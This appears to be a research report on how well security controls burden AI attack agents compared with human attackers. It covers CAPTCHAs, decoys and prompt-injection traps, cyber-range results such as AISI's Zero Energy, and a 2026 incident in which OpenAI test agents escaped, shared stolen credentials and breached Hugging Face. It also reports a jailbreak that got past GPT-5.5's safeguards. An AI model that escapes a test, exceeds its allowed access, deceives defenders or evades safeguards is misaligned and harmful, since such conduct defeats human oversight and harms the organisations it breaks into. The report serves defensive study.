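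The criminals had arranged that call themselves. If the employee had hung up and phoned the finance director on a number from the company directory, even a perfect copy of the director's voice would not have helped the criminals unless they also controlled the director's phone line. We can't tell from one case how often callbacks fail in practice, and a hurried employee may dial the number given in the message.

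A callback takes an employee's time, so it suits payments better than logins. If it takes five minutes and the employee costs $30 an hour, each call costs the defender $2.50. That is far too much for every login but trivial for a $10,000 transfer.

Proof of identity, such as a photo of a passport, is probably weaker than it looks. In Google's 2018 results, phishers easily got past checks based on facts that they could copy from the victim, and a victim can also hand over a photo of a passport. People can't replace a leaked face or date of birth as they can a password, so a thief may be able to use the same documents at many services. A live video check makes this harder, but an attacker who gets past it once may be able to reuse the same method for each new identity. A document does at least tie an account to one name, which lets a service refuse to open a second account for the same person.

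### What honest users pay

Puzzles often burden honest users more than attackers. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023), 1,400 people solved 14,000 puzzles of the kinds popular websites use. On average, ticking a box took 3 to 5 seconds, reading distorted text 9 to 15, and picking out images 15 to 26. Solving times rose by about 3.6 seconds for every 40 years of age. If a person's time is worth $20 an hour, 15 seconds cost 8 cents, about 17 times the highest price that solving services list for a puzzle.

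Software built by earlier researchers often solved CAPTCHAs faster and more accurately than people did. People took 18 to 32 seconds on hCaptcha's image puzzles and got 71% to 81% right, while a program took 15 seconds and got 98% right. For distorted text, a program took less than a second and was almost never wrong.

Puzzles also drive people away. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, between 18% and 45% of participants dropped out after seeing the first puzzle, depending on the task and the pay. Participants who thought they were testing account creation were more than twice as likely to quit as those who knew the study was about puzzles. Dropout on real websites is probably much lower, because a shopper with a full basket has more reason to persist than a participant earning about a dollar.

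Losing even a small share of honest customers to a puzzle can cost more than the attacks it prevents. Suppose a shop gets 100,000 honest logins a day, each worth $2 on average. If a puzzle makes 1% of those customers leave, the shop loses $2,000 a day. If attackers also make 100,000 attempts a day and get into 100 accounts, a puzzle that stopped every attack would be worth having only if each hijacked account cost the shop more than $20.

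If the shop showed the puzzle only to the 5% of honest customers whose logins looked unusual, it would lose $100 a day, and the puzzle would pay for itself if each hijacked account cost the shop $1. But the attackers will stop only if an account is worth less to them than the cost of solving the thousand puzzles it takes to get one, which is at most $5. The puzzle therefore suits accounts that are worth little to a thief but a lot to the shop. It also turns away some customers who use an AI agent to shop for them.

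Phone checks fail honest users in a different way, because people often don't have their phone with them. Google (2019) reported that 38% of users in one experiment didn't have theirs when asked for it. Doerfler and colleagues found that only 48% of logins that triggered a check succeeded in the same session, although a few of the failures will have been hijacking attempts. Within a week, 97% of the users had got in, about the same as the 96% for people who faced only a password.

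People who had chosen to use a second check passed 76% of phone prompts, while those who met one unexpectedly, and could skip it, passed 35%. The first group passed 67% of hardware key checks. Nearly everyone who tried the key succeeded, so most failures came from people who gave up or chose another method, perhaps because they had left the key at home.

The QR check excludes some people. CyberInsider reports complaints from privacy advocates and from developers of alternative phone systems, whose users may have no approved device to scan with. An attacker who buys phones to pass the check will buy approved ones.

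## Do decoys and traps work better against AI agents than against people?

Unlike login checks, decoys place little burden on honest users, who have no reason to touch them. A honeypot is a fake system with nothing of value on it, so anyone who connects to it is suspect. A planted credential is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when used. A tarpit delays attackers by answering very slowly or by giving them endless material to search. Defenders can also plant text that a language model may mistake for its operator's instructions, a technique known as prompt injection.

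| Trap | Main cost to the attacker | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Wasted time, false conclusions, detection | Everyone |
| Planted credential | Detection | Everyone |
| Tarpit | Waiting time, or model tokens if an agent keeps reading | People through delay, agents through volume |
| Planted text | Wasted steps, or obeying the defender | Mainly language models |

### Professional attackers among decoys

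The best evidence on people is the Tularosa study, by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues. It tested 130 professional red-teamers, who attack organizations' systems with permission to find weaknesses. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes how participants spent two days attacking identical copies of a simulated network. One group faced decoys, one was warned of possible deception, one got both the decoys and the warning, and one got neither.

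The decoys and the warning both hindered progress toward the real targets. People who had heard the warning got less far and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys, according to Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*. Participants who believed they were being deceived were more likely to report confusion and self-doubt. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025), citing Ferguson-Walter's thesis, reports that decoys set off the most alarms when nobody had mentioned them. Announcing decoys can therefore help a defender slow people down, but keeping them secret is better for detection.

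### The first traps for language models

AI agents built on 2024 models were easy to trap. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tested Mantis, a system that adds fake, easily broken services to a machine and sends misleading instructions to any agent that breaks into them. Three agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacked three practice machines rated "very easy", with ten attempts per combination. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 6 to 10 of every ten attempts. With it, they succeeded in fewer than 3%, and about 95% of attempts ended with the agent stuck in a tarpit or tricked into giving the defender control of the agent's computer.

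The tarpit was an endless tree of fake folders, and no agent that entered it turned back. Longer folder lists made the agent more expensive to run because the model had to read them. The increase was largest for an agent that reread its recent results at every step and small for one that cut off long inputs. Pasquini and colleagues expected attackers to adapt, but thought the attackers would need people to supervise their agents, which would make attacks harder to scale.

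*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), tested defenses that exploit other weaknesses, such as models' limited memory, mostly without planted instructions. Cordeiro and colleagues report that these defenses protected all eleven practice machines in the test.

### The same traps against 2026 models

Newer models largely ignore such traps. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed 13 fixed traps based on those two projects around 15 vulnerable web applications. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 each made three attempts on every application. They succeeded in 29 of the 60 model-application pairs without traps, and each model's count was the same with all 13 traps in place. The agents ignored six traps because those were unrelated to what they were trying, and dropped five after one or two checks. For the last two, the agents already had better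 evidence from the real target. The targets differed from those in the earlier tests, so newer models may not explain the whole change.

A decoy that responds to the agent worked a little better than a fixed one in *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026). *AgentTrap* tested eight attack agents, with two models each and three runs per pairing, against an application with a real weakness and a decoy beside it. The agents exploited the real weakness in 46 of 48 runs without a defense, 44 with the fixed decoy and 38 with the responsive one. Seven of the eight attacks that the responsive decoy prevented were by agents running DeepSeek models. Agents running Claude models still succeeded in 16 of 18 runs, compared with 17 without a defense.

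Wang, Zhao and colleagues had much more success with their own system, AgentSnare, which uses a small language model to invent files and services as the agent explores. It keeps a record so that later answers agree with earlier ones. None of the 60 pairs ended in a real break-in, compared with 19 when an ordinary honeypot was in the same position and 13 when the honeypot used a language model without such a record. AgentSnare absorbed half of the agents' actions, and 648 of the agents' 724 claims of success rested on fake evidence. But each attempt was limited to 200 actions, and an attacker willing to take more might eventually have returned to the real target.

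### What a warning does to an agent

A warning can help an agent far more than it helped the people in the Tularosa study. Cordeiro and colleagues tested three mid-sized models on networks that mixed real services with well-known free honeypots. With no special instructions, their agent recognized 19% of the honeypots. When its instructions explained the telltale signs, it recognized 97%, and it mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. The same signs were visible in both cases, so the agent had lacked an explanation of what they meant.

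Ferguson-Walter's participants were told only that deception was possible, while the agents in the other study were given a list of signs to look for. People with that list might also have done well, but an attacker has to write it only once to equip every copy of an agent. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) adds that an agent that suspects a decoy can abandon it and use its budget elsewhere, while a fixed script may carry on.

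Decoys without known telltale signs are harder to avoid. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested the decoy-spotting agent against AgentSnare, it broke into none of the 15 applications, compared with three with no defense. It was more careful than an unwarned agent using the same model, but 78% of its claims still rested on fake evidence, compared with 97% for the unwarned agent.

### Counting AI agents on the open internet

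Some honeypots use planted text to find out whether attackers are AI agents. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put servers that looked vulnerable at ten internet addresses and hid requests in the text the servers returned. Scripted bots can't carry out such requests, and people need several seconds to read one and type a reply, but the agents in their trials typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Reworr and Volkov therefore counted a visitor as a potential AI agent if it followed the request, and as a confirmed one if it also answered quickly.

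*Hunting for AI Hackers LLM Agent Honeypot* reported seven potential AI agents and one confirmed among 7.6 million interactions. The dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* later showed 14 potential and three confirmed among 16.6 million interactions, or about one confirmed agent per 5.5 million.

These numbers probably understate how many attackers use AI. A single scripted bot can account for thousands of interactions, and the servers offered only one kind of remote login. The method also mistakes any agent that ignores planted text for an ordinary bot, and it should miss more agents this way as models improve.

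Developers have a strong incentive to train their models to resist planted text, because criminals also use it to hijack ordinary customers' agents. Attackers who use those models get the same protection. They also lose little by having their agents ignore instructions found on a target's systems, since those instructions seldom help someone breaking in.

Some newer traps therefore don't depend on the agent's obedience. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake service that releases its keys only after the visitor does something revealing, such as writing a short explanation of a change. About 90% of the time, the wording, together with the model's name if the agent gave one, was enough to identify which of 15 models had written the explanation. Agents told to give a false name still left useful evidence in their writing. A real attacker could use a model that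 isn't among the 15, though.

### Why a planted credential keeps its value

Attackers can't distrust every credential they find, because they rely on stolen credentials to move through a network. If an intruder finds one real administrator password and three planted ones that look just like it, there is a 75% chance that the first one they try is planted. With nine planted passwords, the chance is 90%. The odds are the same for a person and an AI agent, so the decoys burden both about equally, but using a planted password gives the defender an alarm that honest users should rarely set off.

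Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested this with a small model attacking a fake records service, in 20 sessions for each of three setups:

| Page where the service leaked its key | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented every theft, so the planted key could only help detect attacks. Detection would matter most if the attacker had another way in. The bait's position also mattered. In an earlier trial with one session per setup, a somewhat larger model ignored the decoys beside a real leak and stole the records in six requests.

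In a separate test, Ghifiardi's system blocked an attacker within about 0.3 seconds of a login to its honeypot, even though the attacker held a valid access token. All 100 requests from a legitimate program still went through. But the system blocks one identity at a time, and when several agents attacked together, blocking one left the others with access. An attacker with 40 accounts, like the one at Perplexity, would lose only one of them.

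### Moving the attacker to a copy

A defense can also respond to an alarm by diverting the attacker instead of blocking it. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a language model read an application's code in advance and planned decoys and alarms for it. Once an attacker set off an alarm, a router sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications without this defense and five with it. For ARTEX, an AI attack tool that criminals have used, the defense cut break-ins from 20 to none, and from 15 to none on a set of 20 new applications.

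The attacks often still worked, but on the copy, which ARTEX broke into for 14 of the first 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The decoys therefore protected the application mainly by identifying the attacker early, typically after five or six requests. In the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the first alarm came 28 times from an attack on a page the plan had marked as risky, 15 times from a fake address and eight times from another decoy. It never came from a planted credential.

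Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking the attacker at the same moment, which might have worked just as well. Unlike a block, a copy can mislead the attacker. Across two versions of the defense, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. Opus 4.8 never did so in 80 runs, but it also had a different brief. If the difference comes from the model, attackers may draw fewer false conclusions as they move to stronger models.

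### How much a tarpit can charge

A tarpit that only answers slowly does little to burden an AI agent, for the same reason that lockouts do little. To burden it more, the tarpit has to make the model read or write. In *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026), pointless tasks multiplied the token use of AI scam systems by 568 to 2,487 over 50 rounds of conversation. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a malicious server multiplied the cost of ordinary agents' requests by up to 658, with a single task using more than 60,000 tokens.

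These multiples apply to very small bills. Wang, Zhao and colleagues list a price of $10 per million output tokens for one commercial model. At that price, 60,000 tokens cost 60 cents if the provider bills each one once. The agent in the earlier invented example spent $0.50 on an attempt that returned $1.20 on average, so the extra 60 cents would leave it a profit of ten cents. A slightly larger charge would make the attempt unprofitable, but it would hardly matter to an attacker pursuing a $12,000 prize.

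Attackers can also cap their spending. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces token budgets to protect honest agents from this kind of waste, and an attacker could do the same. But an agent that used up its budget in a tarpit would still have failed to reach the real system.

The defender also pays for the trap. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues propose judging decoys by the attacker's wasted effort divided by the defender's spending. Wang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that AgentSnare would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per trapped agent with leading commercial models, which is more than the invented agent spends on its whole attempt. They avoid those fees by running a small model on one graphics card, though the defender still has to buy and power the card.

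### When honest agents take the bait

Decoys rely on honest users leaving them alone, and AI agents working for honest users may not do so. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but used a planted one it found instead, and the system cut it off. This was a single trial with a small model, but the more a company uses agents, the less reliably its decoy alarms indicate an attack. A tarpit on a public website could also run up the bill for a customer's shopping agent.

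Defenders who use AI agents to test their own systems face the same dangers as attackers. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes seven traps that the security firm NebuSec built for ARTEX. Six of them ran NebuSec's code inside the tool's software container in 33 of 36 laboratory runs, and the seventh did so in all eight of its runs, without any prompt injection. A hostile server could do the same to a company's testing agent. David recommends giving each task a disposable, isolated environment with no secrets and limited network access. Similar isolation protected one agent in the AgentTrap test because its attack tools couldn't reach the key that the decoy tried to steal.

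Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that using such traps to break into an attacker's computer also raises legal and ethical problems. The computer may be a hijacked machine that belongs to somebody else.

Attackers can also deceive defenders, as the agent at Hugging Face did by generating decoy activity. Cordeiro and colleagues found that attackers could disable one common honeypot while basic checks still showed it as running, and could falsify the data that a second honeypot reported.

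Mistaking a legitimate visitor for an attacker does less harm when the defender can undo it. Ghifiardi's block expires after 15 minutes. Roh and colleagues' router never returns a diverted visitor to the real application, so a misjudged customer would stay on the copy. The router misjudged none of the 117 test visits by a harmless program, but that program only followed links and never logged in, searched or uploaded anything.

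## What stops AI attackers in controlled tests?

Most decoy experiments put an agent in front of a single application, but a real intruder has to cross a network. Researchers use cyber ranges to test whether an AI agent can do that. They start the agent on one machine, give it a goal and a budget of model tokens, and let it work without help. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved to ranges because ordinary hacking puzzles were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

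AISI's first ranges score an agent by how far it gets along a planned chain of steps. Other ranges count the planted secrets, called flags, that the agent retrieves, or the machines it fully controls. A low score doesn't always mean that a defense worked. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), 8 of 10 Claude Opus 4.5 runs against a commercial practice network of 15 machines ended early because of technical faults such as dropped connections. High scores can mislead too. One run with the newer Opus 4.6 reached 19 of 27 flags, but the agent had looked up published solutions, so only 14 counted.

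According to AISI, its early ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so λ in Lohn's formula was zero.

### From three runs in ten to every run

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates a small and weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Scores were still rising when the models reached the token limit. Mythos Preview didn't finish Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

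| Range | Model | Month (2026) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
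| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In February, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Progress continued in the second half of the year. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on current commercial products with no planted flaws, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

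Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has built, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route to the goal, so the models had to find weaknesses its builders hadn't meant to leave. They began with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrator privileges on the research department's Windows systems. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

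GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time of the fastest run in its title. AISI left a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run out of the count because an infrastructure problem ended it early.

### What an attempt costs now

MalwareTech's estimate for the April attempts assumes that the model used its whole budget, at $25 to $125 per million tokens. The price depends on the share of tokens the model wrote, which cost more than those it read. The second row of the table applies the same prices to the May results, and the last two rows use AISI's own median costs.

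| Test | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April version of Mythos Preview | $2,500–$12,500 | 30% | $8,300–$41,700 |
| The Last Ones, later version | $2,500–$12,500 | 60% | $4,200–$20,800 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | $429 | 100% | $429 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | 100% | $168 |

Several findings from early 2026 are therefore out of date, including the 30% success rate, the cost of $8,000 or more per success, and the conclusion that a person was the cheaper attacker for a long intrusion. MalwareTech wrote that a criminal could easily hire several people for the price of one successful AI attack. At $60 an hour, $168 now buys 2.8 hours of a professional's time, and few people, if any, could take over Zero Energy that quickly.

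The fall in cost is probably smaller than the table suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million model tokens, so AISI's figure works out to $2.30 per million, less than a tenth of MalwareTech's lowest price. Agents reread much of their own record at every step, and providers usually charge less for text a model has already processed. If the April attempts had also cost $2.30 per million tokens, each would have cost $230, or $767 per success. The cost per success would then have fallen by a factor of about five instead of 50 or more, though on a much harder network.

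Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty, and at that rate each success would cost about $215. By the break-even rule, the attack would still be profitable against any target worth more than a few hundred dollars. A tedious control that tripled the agent's work would raise the cost per success to about $500 and protect only low-value targets.

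### What the hardest range left out

Zero Energy had many of the controls that security guides recommend, but AISI also had to leave some out.

| Present | Absent or switched off |
|---|---|
| Single sign-on (one central login for many systems) | Anyone, human or AI, responding to alerts |
| A separate workstation for administrators' work | Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets in Windows |
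| Signed or encrypted internal traffic | Security patches from September 2026 onward |
| Automated endpoint protection, which looks for malicious activity on each computer | Cloud login services and real users |

None of the controls in the left column stopped either Astra model in any completed run. But AISI turned off Credential Guard, one of MalwareTech's examples of a hard barrier, because it didn't work well in a simulated network, so the result can't settle the dispute over friction and hard barriers. A router misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended.

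Something in the network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), all three models came out between July and November 2026, so whatever stopped the weakest of them failed to stop a model released at most a few months later. Some apparent barriers may stop an attacker only until it knows enough to get past them, unlike a credential that never leaves a chip. AISI didn't run the same models on a version of the network without the controls, so nobody can say which controls GPT-5.6 Sol failed to get past.

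The lack of a response team probably matters most, because these attacks were slow. Criminals reach a second system in 29 minutes on average, while GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 15 hours to gain full control of its target. If a defender noticed and removed intruders after five hours on average, Lohn's formula implies that the median run would escape notice about 5% of the time and the fastest run about 35%. With a 24-hour average, the median run would succeed about 53% of the time. The calculation assumes that the chance of detection stays constant over time. An agent told to be quiet might be harder to notice but would probably also be slower.

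KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC, the UK's national cyber security agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into hardened organizations. The NCSC still thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards, but that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

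### Adding defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared the same networks with and without defenders, although the defenders were also AI agents. Both the attacker and the defenders ran Opus 4.6, and each attack lasted an hour. The table shows the flags the attacker captured and what the defenders cost in model tokens.

| Defense | Flags taken, 6 machines | Defender's cost | Flags taken, 30 machines | Defender's cost |
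|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | – | 20 of 30 | – |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | $10.39 | 18 to 21 of 30 | $1.85–$2.30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | $11 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | $2.81 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

Guarding one machine achieved little because the attacker moved on to another with the same flaw. Defenders that covered the whole network closed every route, mostly by restricting remote logins, removing excess permissions and setting firewalls to refuse connections by default. On the small network, the agent in charge of all six machines did this within three minutes. The approach worked by removing routes rather than slowing the attacker, and the cheapest version cost less than $3.

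The score counted only flags, not whether customers could still use the servers. In one case the defending agent set a firewall so strictly that it locked itself out of the machine it was guarding. Because a defense can succeed by blocking everyone, including customers, the true cost of these defenses could be far higher than a few dollars.

Some ordinary controls also hindered the attacker in the undefended runs. On the 30-machine network, patches blocked two of its attempts to gain higher privileges, but an unchanged default password gave it the same privileges. The attacker missed ten flags because it never got into the separate part of the network that held the databases.

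The same team then used two more realistic ranges, giving the defender a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network. On a military range, the attacker controlled all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a company range, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed, and the attacker took 45% fewer machines. When a smaller model defended the company range, it noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had, but it never replaced the stolen credentials and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. This supports MalwareTech's complaint that faster alerts don't help an organization that fails to act on them.

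In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers ran 20 more contests, ten on a company network and ten on a military one. Opus 4.6 attacked while imitating five state-linked hacking groups, and two different models defended. The attacker won every company contest and no military ones, whichever group it imitated and whichever model defended. In eight of the company contests, it took over the defenders' own software for managing computers and used it against them, so adding a defensive tool can also give an intruder something to use.

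Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome, but they tested only two networks, so any difference between them could explain the results. Time may also matter, because attackers in the contests had five and a half hours, while an unopposed attacker had earlier needed about 48 hours to take over the military network and four for the company one. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer contests wouldn't have changed the results, because the attackers on the military network had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans. Newer models might not run out so soon.

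None of these tests isolated the effect of multi-factor login, which requires something more than a password. Google's 2018 figures on login checks are still the better evidence of that effect, although they cover only bots and people, not AI agents.

### A control that burdens only AI agents

AI companies build safeguards into their models to make them refuse to help with attacks. Of all the defenses, this one burdens automated attackers the most relative to human ones, because it doesn't affect a person who attacks by hand. AISI switched the safeguards off for Zero Energy, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can make them do.

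Safeguards can fail. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a method that got GPT-5.5 to comply with every malicious cyber request they tried. At $60 an hour, that work would cost $360, or $3.60 per attack if an attacker reused the method 100 times. This estimate leaves out OpenAI's ability to close an attacker's account. OpenAI later updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

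Nobody can enforce safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In August 2026, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* described the gap between open-weight and frontier models as time for defenders to prepare. The gap varies by model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about to become open-weight, performed well below the newest closed models. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best cyber capability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. Safeguards on closed models therefore probably delay criminals by months, and the costs measured on Zero Energy are a reasonable guide to what criminals will pay after that.

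### Agents beside human testers

Several studies compared AI agents with people, but they varied the attacker, not the defense. Lin and colleagues' university experiment is the most realistic because it used a live network. Everyone faced the same controls, so the results can't show which controls slowed one group more than the other.

The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes two Palisade Research contests with thousands of participants, in which agents beat most of the human teams. The contests were puzzles with no defenders. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, participants had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and both novices and technically trained people found the harder puzzles very difficult. RAND reports that people without security expertise can now solve all of them with an AI agent. It also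 notes that such tests don't measure how much AI helps defenders.

Human completion times are uncertain. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few of the human timings cover them. The 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate. Comparisons between agents and people are therefore least reliable for long intrusions, where the cost of a professional's time matters most.

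### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested both human attackers and AI agents on the same network with and without the same defense. The Tularosa study tested 130 professionals with and without decoys, and other researchers did the same with AI agents, but the targets and measures of success were different.

The experiment would need identical copies of several different networks, since layout seems to matter so much. The attackers would be professional testers, AI agents and a scripted bot, which is included because MalwareTech argues that an ordinary script could do most of this work. Researchers would randomly assign each attacker to a network with no added control or to one with a single control from the list below. The predictions follow from the economics of each control.

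| Control, added alone | Who it should burden more |
|---|---|
| Lockout after ten failed logins | Agents, if there are few accounts to try |
| Access tokens that expire after an hour | People |
| Device-bound credentials | Both about equally |
| Isolated login secrets | Both about equally |
| A team that responds to alerts within 30 minutes | Whoever is slower or noisier |

The main outcome would be whether the attacker gained administrator privileges within a fixed time. Researchers should also record the hours and money spent, the time until the first alert, and the time until the defenders removed the attacker. They would need ordinary users doing normal work on the same networks to show how much each control slows them down, because otherwise a firewall that blocks everyone would score best.

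The differential burden is then a ratio. Let *A* be an agent's cost per success and *H* a person's, with 1 for the network with the control and 0 for the one without:

*D* = (*A*₁/*A*₀) / (*H*₁/*H*₀)

A value of *D* above 1 means the control burdens agents more than people. Suppose an attempt costs $1,200 for a person (20 hours at $60 an hour) and $168 for an agent, and the control lowers the success rate from 80% to 40% for people and from 80% to 70% for agents. The cost per success rises from $1,500 to $3,000 for people and from $210 to $240 for agents, so *D* is about 0.57. A control that stopped either kind of attacker completely would make the ratio meaningless, so the success rates need to be reported separately.

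In this example the control takes 40 percentage points off people's success rate and 10 off agents'. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 30-point difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need this many attempts in each of the four groups:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.3² ≈ 67

That is 134 professionals, about as many as the Tularosa study recruited, and 134 agent attempts. The professionals' time would cost about $161,000 and the agents' model tokens about $22,500. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many attempts. Testing all five controls against one shared comparison group would take 402 professionals and about $482,000 in wages. Having each person attack two different networks, one with a control and one without, would halve the number of recruits and keep differences in skill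 from distorting the comparison.

The agents' half of the experiment is cheap enough to run now. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price. If switching on Credential Guard or adding a response team cut the model's successes from 12 of 12 to 6 of 12, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 70.

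## What do real intrusions show about which controls held?

Unlike AISI's ranges, real intrusions involve working businesses and staff who may or may not answer an alert. But they have no comparison group, and outsiders rarely learn which of the attacker's attempts failed. Failed attempts are known for the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face because the company recovered logs of them from a machine the attacker had used as a base.

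### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for its answers. OpenAI had switched off their usual safeguards for the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attackers as a single autonomous system, but OpenAI later reported that many agents, working on separate tests, had found one another's notes on an internal server and used the server to share stolen credentials.

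The main events, with times in UTC, come from OpenAI's report and *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze. A cluster is a group of machines that run a company's programs under shared control.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine gives an agent its stored secrets |
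| Saturday, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| Saturday, 19:53 | Agents gain full control of one machine |
| Saturday, 22:43 | One stolen credential gives them administrator powers over several clusters |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code |
| Monday, 14:14 | The last recorded action, after the security team cuts network access |

According to OpenAI, that credential was used closer to midnight, and just under 13 hours passed between the first command and control over several clusters.

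Once they had a foothold, the agents were slower than human criminals. They took 3 hours 46 minutes to get from their first command to higher privileges, about eight times the 29-minute average for criminals in 2025. They used the same flaw to enter more machines within two hours, but even that time would be nearly four times the average.

The agents were active throughout the intrusion. On Saturday alone they took 7,677 of the 17,613 recovered actions, an average of one every 11 seconds. Most actions failed (Fortune, 2026). In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale counts only 56 actions that copied data out, about 0.3% of the total. The agents reached five datasets containing answers to hacking exercises, and Hugging Face found no other customer content affected.

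### Controls that refused the agents

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) lists several requests that Hugging Face's systems refused. The table combines them with details from OpenAI, Hatagale and the security company Elastic.

| Control | What it refused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| List of web addresses that data-processing machines could fetch from | Early requests for the machines' cloud credentials | The agents obtained secrets by a route the list didn't cover |
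| Narrow permissions on cloud accounts | 84 operations on the credential store, and every real attempt to change cloud resources | The agents took credentials from less protected places |
| List of machines allowed to connect to a managed database | The connection | The agents read limited database contents through machines they controlled |
| Rules on what the build system could run | A malicious build script | No malicious change reached the company's code |

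All four are hard barriers. They held for what they covered, but the agents usually went around them. The first row is the clearest case, since a list of permitted web addresses has no effect on a request that doesn't use a web address.

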